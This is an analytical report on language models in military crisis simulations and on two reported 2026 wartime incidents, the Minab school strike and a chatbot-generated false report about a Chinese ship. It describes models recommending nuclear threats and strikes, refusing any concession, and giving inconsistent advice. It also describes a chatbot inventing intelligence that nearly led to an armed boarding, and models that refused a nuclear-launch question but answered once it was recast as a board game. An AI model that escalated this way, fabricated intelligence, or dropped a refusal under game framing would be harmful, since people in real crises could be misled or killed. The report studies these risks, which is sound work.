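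Players also face no real consequences. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and compressed timelines may make them take more risks than they would in a real crisis, but replies that professionals generally take wargames seriously because they may have to run similar operations one day. A stronger answer is that his design compares teams playing under the same low stakes. If those stakes made all seven teams equally bold, they can't explain why only the teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. The stakes could have affected the two groups differently, but four invented deaths probably cause less anger than four real ones, so the game may have understated the difference between the groups.

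Lin-Greenberg compensates for small samples by examining the teams' discussions as well as their decisions. All three teams that lost a crew talked about degrading Katunia's military capabilities, and two expressed a desire to punish it. None of the drone teams did either. These discussions make the explanation more convincing than the count of three against zero would alone, although people don't always give their real reasons in a meeting. Transcripts help less when a game finds no difference, because even a long discussion of a fact may not show whether it would have changed a larger group's decisions.

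Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial because no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis. They would be more useful with a broader range of players. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased toward the American perspective, and CSIS wants more players from outside the United States. When Americans play China, the result depends on what they already believe about Beijing. The officials who dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 would probably also have kept China out of the war if they had played its side in a wargame.

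## Simulations in which language models decide

A wargame with human experts takes a lot of organizing and usually produces a few dozen decisions. Language models can play the same crisis thousands of times at little cost, and researchers can change one sentence of the briefing and rerun the game. Several groups have therefore let the models make the decisions to see what they tend to choose.

In the usual design, researchers tell a model that it leads or advises a country and brief it on the country's aims, its forces and the latest events. The model writes out some reasoning and picks from a list of actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. The simplest tests stop there, while longer ones update the situation and ask again, with other models playing the rival countries. The researchers rank the actions by severity beforehand, often on an "escalation ladder", an idea made famous by the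 Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They count how often the model picks the severe ones.

### Eight nations in fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited example. It tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented nations, some of which wanted to overturn the existing order. Over 14 simulated days, each nation could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27 and send unlimited messages. Each model went through ten simulations from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

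A calming action scored −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear action 60. A nation would therefore need 30 calming actions to offset one nuclear action in its score. The researchers chose these weights by judgment, though they also tried two other scales.

All five models escalated at the start, even without provocation, and none clearly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that could predict these jumps. The models also kept building up their forces, although disarmament was an available action.

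GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's eight nations took nearly 600 actions per two-week simulation, of which an average of 1.2 (0.21%) were nuclear. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 nuclear actions, once with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that safety training makes a large difference. Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept.

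### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers loosely modeled on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

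The ladder had 30 steps. Eight were concessions, one was "Return to Start Line", eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each step a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The figure may be slightly high, because it covers every step from a limited strike (450) upward, and two of those steps are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, but the simulation's accident rule, which occasionally raised a nuclear move to a higher step, turned it into an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 had described one of these moves as "strictly limited to military targets". Its opponent could not know that part of the attack was an accident.

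Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive and more successful. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, and the highest step it reached in such games was typically 175, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a fixed last turn, it won six out of eight, and its typical maximum rose to 900, beyond threatening the enemy's cities. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a fixed last turn, partly because it treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness.

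However, the deadline games also used different stories. In one, the model read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The games do show that a model can look restrained under one kind of briefing and behave very differently under another, so a military that tested only the first kind would learn little about how the model behaves under the second.

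In Payne's simulations, the models sometimes undid their own moves but never made a concession. In about 650 decisions, they chose none of the eight concessions, not even the purely symbolic one. They did choose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, or about 7% of the time. That option was described as returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which most governments would call a withdrawal, so Payne's most striking result, that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, is narrower than it sounds.

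The rules gave the models good reason not to concede. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the briefing included a warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down. A human player who had studied these rules might not have conceded either. But the rules did not force either side to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory.

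### 380,000 answers on nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with 151 scenarios instead of a game. Each scenario calls for one recommendation, with no points to win and no opponent to beat. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios so that different real countries could be put in the deciding role. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, the lead contractor on the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning project.

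Eight models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each model answered 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

| Task | Scenarios | Most forceful choice | Lowest and highest model | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
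| Escalation in a crisis | 76 | Threaten or use nuclear weapons | ERNIE 8%, GLM 23% | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | Refuse to cooperate | ERNIE 41%, GLM 72% | 65% |
| Stopping another state's nuclear program | 25 | Intervene strongly | Claude under 1%, DeepSeek 9% | 63% |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | 25 | Seek them | Three models 0%, GLM 1% | 99% |

Nearly all the nuclear choices in the first row were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a CSIS commentary published before the two presidents' summit in May 2026, put DeepSeek's rate of nuclear use above 10%, apparently based on an earlier version of the study with seven models. The August figures are better to use because the researchers have released the scenarios and answers behind them.

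A model's behavior in a crisis was a poor predictor of whether it would cooperate on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful in escalation, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate (58%), but it also had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use (1.9%) and turned down 69% of the arms-control proposals. An agency that tested a model only on crises could easily misjudge the advice the model would give in a negotiation.

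The arms-control refusals may be due more to the question than to the models, though, because it offered only two options, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Advice for Washington and advice for Beijing

The same two organizations had already built a benchmark for foreign policy in general. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries in these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

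Given only a choice between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern largely held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* later added DeepSeek-V3 and found that every model was also more hawkish when advising France than Russia or China.

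In a US-China crisis, an American staff might therefore get more aggressive advice than a Chinese staff using the same software. And if the Americans used the model to simulate Beijing's decisions, the simulated opponent might be milder than the real one.

The countries rank differently on nuclear questions. Averaged across the eight models in the August benchmark, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. China ranked just below Britain. Some of these differences may reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The United States also has less need of nuclear threats because its conventional forces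 are so strong, which might explain why the models advised it most often to use force and least often to threaten nuclear war.

A model's country of origin is a weaker guide to how readily it escalates. CSIS's May commentary warned about Chinese models, DeepSeek in particular, but it also reported that Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory as Qwen2, which chose escalation almost 45% of the time. In the August benchmark, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often, and all three are Chinese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute among allies over Greenland, does report systematic differences between Chinese and Western models. It tested the newest models of any of these studies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2. The PLA units that asked for DeepSeek and Qwen would learn more from testing the particular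 versions than from knowing their origin.

### The same crisis, asked twice

A staff officer who asks a model the same question twice may get two different plans. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested this with five models, the best of which were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used the Taiwan Strait crisis from the Stanford wargame but removed the list of actions, so the models answered in their own words.

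The researchers scored each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). To calibrate the scale, they first altered some ordinary texts. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in content. All five models produced such differences when given the same briefing 20 times. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the second advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defenses to the fleet.

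Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Lowering it helped, but even at zero, rewording the briefing without changing its meaning still led to different recommendations. Two officers who described the same crisis in different words could therefore get different advice without knowing why.

Human advisers disagree too, and neither this study nor the nuclear benchmark measured how much experts would vary on the same questions. Some variety is useful if a commander sees all of it, but a commander who sees only one answer may assume the model would give it every time. In the nuclear benchmark, 24% of escalation prompts drew a nuclear option in some of a model's five runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. Asking several times would easily reveal this inconsistency, but it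 would not make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Why models escalate

Nobody has established the cause, partly because the companies don't publish their training data. The studies point to several likely contributors.

One possible explanation for the models' tendency to escalate is what they have read. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write far more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. They did not test the idea, but a later experiment gives it some indirect support. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English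 runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up, an English briefing led to a launch recommendation 93% of the time with an instruction to reason in English, and 37% of the time with an instruction to reason in Japanese. Touchent thinks Japanese texts may carry associations from the atomic bombings, though none of the models mentioned Hiroshima. Five of the nine models showed no language effect and recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

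Later training also matters, as GPT-4-Base showed. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games because it was trained on human ratings, which reward harmless-sounding answers. If he is right, this training meant that more pressure was needed to make the model escalate, but it did not rule escalation out.

Instructions can create that pressure. Touchent's prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, that launching would win at once and that the other side could not retaliate. It did not mention civilians. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4 points. The other five models did not change significantly. In the Greenland simulation, emphasizing coercion in the wording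 made all eight models more escalatory, while emphasizing norms greatly reduced escalation. That simulation counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so its results are weak evidence about nuclear war. The effect of norms is still encouraging, because a headquarters can write its own instructions.

The options offered also affect what models choose. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force when that option was available. All seven models were less likely to pick a major intervention when the list included a minor one. Real officials have many more choices, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for better intelligence, none of which was on the nuclear benchmark's list.

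Role-play may also affect the results. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A model that treats the exercise as a game may simply be playing to win. That makes the results less alarming, but they are still relevant because militaries also give their planning tools a role, an objective and an imaginary enemy, and a model may have no reliable way to tell an exercise from a war.

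### Why the rates are not odds of war

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies. In Touchent's game, it recommended a nuclear launch in every English run. In the nuclear benchmark, it recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. In Payne's crises, it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Each result describes the model's behavior in a particular setup, so none of them can be read as its general probability of starting a nuclear war.

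Some of the difference arises because Payne counts games, while the benchmark counts single answers. The average game had about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). The share of options that are nuclear also matters. Six of Payne's 30 steps counted as tactical nuclear use or worse, so a program that picked steps at random would cross that line in more than 99% of games of average length. In the benchmark, two of the five options in a crisis were nuclear, so random picking would give a rate of 40%, well above the models' 8% to 23%. Doing better than chance is a very low standard for a national leader, but 95% of games and 23% of answers can't be interpreted without accounting for the number of decisions and the share of nuclear options.

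Estimating a real probability of war would also require several numbers that no simulation provides. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of a serious US-China crisis in a given year, the staff consult a model in half of such crises, the model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, and the president follows that advice 1% of the time. The chance of a nuclear threat by this route is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 20,000 a year. The simulations help estimate only the 20%, and only for scenarios written to be tense. Even then, the important question is whether the advice is worse than a person's would have been, and answering it requires a comparison with people, as in the Stanford game.

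Comparisons within a study are much stronger evidence than the rates it reports. They show that models differ, that small changes in a briefing can change a recommendation, and that good behavior on one task or in one language may not carry over to another.

### Does it matter if no chatbot is in command?

No military lets a language model command, which is the obvious objection to all this work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes to give such decisions to language models. In his games, as in those of Rivera and colleagues, a model's choice took effect at once, and no human could reject or delay it.

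The objection is right about command, and it rules out the most frightening interpretation of the results. It is weaker against the worry that models with the same tendencies will advise commanders. CSIS argues that a model in an advisory role can frame the choices and shape what officials see as an acceptable response. Suppose an officer would recommend force in 20 of 100 crises, and the software recommends it in those 20 and 25 others. If the officer defers to the software in 46% of their disagreements, roughly the rate in the aircraft experiments, the officer will sign recommendations for force in 31 or 32 crises.

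In that example, the officer is the only check. A president hears from many advisers, most of whom would notice a proposal to threaten nuclear war. The influence could also run the other way, with a cautious model restraining an aggressive officer. None of these simulations put a person between the model and the decision, and Jensen and colleagues list that as future work. They also point out that a military's version of a model, with its own instructions and documents, may behave differently from the public one. So the reply to the objection is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is.

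A model's influence would probably be strongest early, when staff are drafting options and nobody senior is reviewing them. A model that never chooses a concession when it is losing may not include one when it drafts a plan. Staff can correct that omission by always asking for at least one option that lets both sides back down.

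## AI in wartime use: the Minab school strike and the Chinese ship

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the American military used AI to help choose targets, reportedly on a larger scale than it ever had before.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post figure quoted in Air Force Times. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reports from several American newspapers, says US forces hit more than 3,000 targets within days.

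It is less clear how many of these targets the software found. The Decoder reports that Claude made about 1,000 suggestions on the first day, while Air Force Times mentions hundreds of sets of coordinates. Both figures count what the software produced, so they don't show how many targets a staff without AI would have missed or how many were wrong.

The pace would probably be hard to repeat against China. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half the targets on his country's front because Russian forces camouflage them. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. Iran's fixed bases fit that description much better than China's missile trucks do.

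Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, mentions that someone linked to Iran had also been using AI, in this case Claude, to track US naval forces, and that Anthropic had recently disrupted this. The person worked from public sources, such as transponder signals and commercial satellite images, so even a country with few satellites of its own could do something similar.

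### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, including adults and more than 100 children under 12. The Los Angeles Times later reported that about 120 children were killed.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and posted on social media.

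American records still listed the building as a naval facility. The Los Angeles Times found that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry.

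The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years or more after the wall went up. Even the old pictures should therefore have shown that the building was no longer part of the base, although the wall alone would not have identified it as a school.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years out of date.

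Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war. US doctrine also offers an optional step called vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, and Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Both were describing what should happen. If staff did vet the target, the case is in some ways more worrying, because checking the same old record again would have confirmed the target, as happened in Belgrade in 1999.

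The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). American investigators had concluded early on that US forces were probably responsible. Newsweek adds that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The evidence for outdated intelligence is much stronger than the evidence for too much reliance on AI. The warning that the Los Angeles Times describes in detail is the analyst's 2019 note, which commanders could not have ignored because they never received it.

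### Old data and fast software

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike, because people had left stale data in the records that fed Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

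The companies have an interest in giving these answers, and outsiders can't test them while the Pentagon withholds its findings. Palantir's statement also doesn't rule out that Maven misled its users. A program that displays a seven-year-old record exactly as entered has not malfunctioned, but it can still mislead users if it doesn't also show the record's age. Whether Maven showed the age is not public.

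The outdated database record looks like the main cause of the strike. If it had been correct, the school would very probably have survived even with the same software, because planners would have seen that the building was a school. A planner working by hand from the old database, without AI, could easily have chosen the building anyway. The CIA made that kind of mistake in Belgrade with paper maps.

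It is harder to judge what more time would have done. Suppose that properly checking a target takes an analyst one hour, enough to find a recent photograph and search for the address online. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 1,000 hours, and 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts would finish in just over four days. The United States had those four days, because it helped choose when the war began. The average of 86 seconds per target measures how fast the missiles landed, not how long anyone had to consider each target. Unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, planners of an opening strike on fixed buildings can rarely say they had no time to check.

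Even if the software had no fault, speed could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets, including wrong ones. An AI-enabled command system lets a military use more of its database in a day, including entries that nobody has looked at for years.

The automated legal justifications could have added to the problem. A lawyer reading a well-written argument for striking a naval facility will find nothing wrong with it if the argument and the target file both rely on the same false entry. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab, but the Belgrade reviews had the same weakness.

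Software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the data people had used to train it. The program had no part in the Iran war, but a staff that relied on its confidence scores to decide which targets to check would have missed most of its errors.

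In February, the month the war began, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report that Air Force Times cites. Air Force Times links these cuts to the strike. The connection is plausible but unproven, because the outdated record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the 2019 note was lost long before the cuts.

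Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had already declined as a career during two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If he is right, the military brought in software that multiplies the number of targets while it was short of people trained to question those targets.

Some targeting experts hope that better-connected systems and more AI will reduce such errors. A program could compare each entry in the target database with a public service such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. This would be cheap, and it would probably have worked for a school with its own website. An analyst could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

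The proposal relies on combining public information with secret records. A chatbot combined the two in another case from the same war, but the result was very different.

### A report about a Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), about a Chinese ship that was in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. The article is based on accounts from four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

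An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst put it into a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.

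The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military, and officers began to plan an interception. Officials looked closely at the report only shortly before the operation was due to start. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the military had taken no action on the water by then, and the ship continued its voyage.

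Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage of CNN's story in which all four sources describe the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed Americans were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other person said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

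Later retellings blur these distinctions. The Jerusalem Post reports that the analyst discovered the mistake, while CNN reports that officials discovered it in the analyst's work. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch, while Ynet says only that the information came from there. Nearly all of the many articles about the incident repeat one story, so they add little to the evidence.

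The table shows how the report went from the chatbot to the aircraft. The middle column lists checks that would be normal for important intelligence, though no one has confirmed that they were required in this case.

| Stage | Check that could have caught the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks the chatbot about the cargo | Compare the answer with the original intelligence | The analyst did not notice the error |
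| AI turns the answer into a formal report | Mark which parts came from AI and what evidence supports them | The report looked like any other |
| The report circulates | Have a second analyst or an independent source confirm the cargo | If anyone tried, the error survived |
| Forces prepare to board | Verify the report before sending aircraft | Preparations went ahead |
| The operation is about to begin | Examine where the claim came from | Officials did so and stopped the operation |

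The first failure is the kind of automation bias that researchers have measured in experiments. The second did more damage. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows what it is and may doubt it, but once that answer is formatted as a standard report, the next reader has no reason to treat it differently from one written by human analysts.

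The second use of AI only polished the report's wording and added no support for its claims, though using AI twice may also have felt like extra care.

Officers had grounds for doubt even before they looked at the evidence. Ships that carry nuclear components are so rare that even a very good screening tool would flag mostly innocent ones, although the war with Iran made such a cargo more plausible than usual. The claim was also unusually important because it concerned a nuclear-armed country's ship. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that analysts should keep to the long-standing practice of checking information against several sources. The chatbot drew on several sources, but that does not amount to several independent judgments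 about the cargo.

The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and its staff to use appropriate judgment. These principles helped somewhat here, because once officials looked into the report, they could trace it to a chatbot. But organizations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so an officer who receives a report from another command may not know what its writers checked, or whether they used AI at all.

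The last check caught the error, which supports keeping people in the process. How strongly it does so depends on why someone checked the intelligence. If every boarding of a foreign ship requires tracing the intelligence back to its source, the system worked as designed, though late and at some expense. If one officer happened to find the wording odd, the next faulty report might get through. In the Belgrade case, one officer's doubts about the target came too late. It is unclear from CNN's account whether the check on the Chinese ship was required or a matter of chance.

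### Did it almost start a war?

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat, according to Menon in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. Readers have to take one anonymous source's word that the report was "entirely false", though that source may well know what the cargo was.

The chatbot is also unidentified, and may have been a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the distinction may matter less than it seems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's staff portal, GenAI.mil, added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini only on August 31. Nothing published connects the portal with the incident. Without the model's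 name and the analyst's exact question, outsiders cannot tell whether a newer model would have avoided the mistake or whether a leading question invited it.

The date is known only as "spring." The exact date matters because American commanders were probably more hurried, and perhaps more inclined to expect the worst, in the first days of the war than after the ceasefire announced in April.

The largest unknown is how China would have reacted. For a war to start, the boarding would have had to go ahead and go badly, for instance with deaths among the ship's crew. Beijing would then have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to let the fighting grow. Suppose the boarding was certain to go ahead without the last check, and the chances were 10% that it would go badly, 10% that Beijing would then respond with force, and 20% that the fighting would then grow into a war.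 The chance of war would have been 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. Doubling each of the three chances raises it to about one in 60. Nobody knows the real figures, but both results seem too low to say that the incident almost caused a war.

Past crises also suggest that Beijing would have had other options. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. American analysts had made that mistake without using a chatbot. China was furious and Washington refused to apologize, but nobody fired a shot. Diplomats also settled the crises over Belgrade and Hainan, even though Chinese citizens died in both.

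Those cases are only partly reassuring. Inspectors boarded the Yinhe in port after negotiations. In 2026, by contrast, armed troops were preparing to board a ship in a region at war because of a false report, which many of them presumably believed. A nervous sailor on either side could have started shooting. The two militaries have channels for incidents at sea, but Beijing might not have believed that a chatbot had invented the evidence, just as it did not believe the American explanation for the Belgrade embassy bombing.

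Chinese reaction to the news was mild. *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said cooperation on AI safety was a practical requirement for managing crises and need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. This reaction is a poor guide to what would have happened if the operation had gone ahead in the spring. Chinese commentators were responding months later, a few days before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, to an operation that the Americans had stopped themselves.

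A false report probably came close to causing an armed boarding. Several people support this account reasonably well, although they are anonymous and may have heard some of it from one another. The Maritime Executive describes the episode less dramatically than CNN's source, calling it a misuse of resources because officials caught the error in time. Even so, a one-in-500 chance of war with China would be an appalling risk to run by accident. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. If the military ran such a risk several times a year, the low odds of war in each incident would be much less reassuring.

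The incident fits one part of the argument about escalation fairly well. The software gave people a false reason for an act they fully intended to carry out, but it did not fire anything or take the decision away from them.

### Errors that nobody hears about

The public learned of the Minab error because a missile destroyed a school and killed more than 100 children. If the same kind of outdated entry had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, hardly anyone outside the military would have known. The ship incident became public when four people talked to CNN several months later. Reporters never hear about most errors caught at a desk, or about the cases in which software alerts a planner to a clinic and the planner removes it from the target list.

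Dividing one school by the 3,000 or more targets that American forces hit in the first days would not give a reliable error rate. The true rate could be considerably higher, because mistakes at less visible sites might go unnoticed. The figure also would not show whether AI made things better or worse, because there is no way to know how the first week of the war would have gone without Maven.

Outsiders can learn little from one public failure, as an invented example shows. Two intelligence agencies each send out 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year. At the first agency, 20 reports contain a dangerous error, and reviewers catch 95% of them. At the second, 200 do, and reviewers catch 99.5%. Each agency lets one dangerous report through, and newspapers cover one near miss at each. The second agency's software makes ten times as many dangerous errors, but its reviewers miss a tenth as large a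 share of them. From the news coverage, an outsider couldn't tell whether to fix the software or the reviewing.

The two cases prove that an outdated record can get through several reviews and a modern targeting system and lead to a strike on a school. They also prove that a chatbot's mistake can get past an analyst into a formal report, reach a military staff and lead it to launch aircraft. Before 2026, the second kind of failure was mostly a hypothetical risk described in think-tank papers.

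### The senators' letter

Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for an investigation that could fill some of these gaps. They are their party's senior members on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defense spending. Their request was public by September 19, the day after CNN's story (Kalaycı, 2026, *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı*).

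The senators wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators wanted inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to have unrestricted access to both incidents and to disclose more of their findings. They also asked the inspectors general to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had not become public. This last request is the most useful, because two known cases can't show how common such failures are.

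The letter is not independent evidence for either account. It cites public reports, and in the case of the ship it refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". Warner may know more from classified briefings, but he could not have said so in a public letter. The senators also describe Minab as a case in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data. That is probably fair, but it emphasizes the software over the neglected database, and the evidence supports the opposite emphasis.

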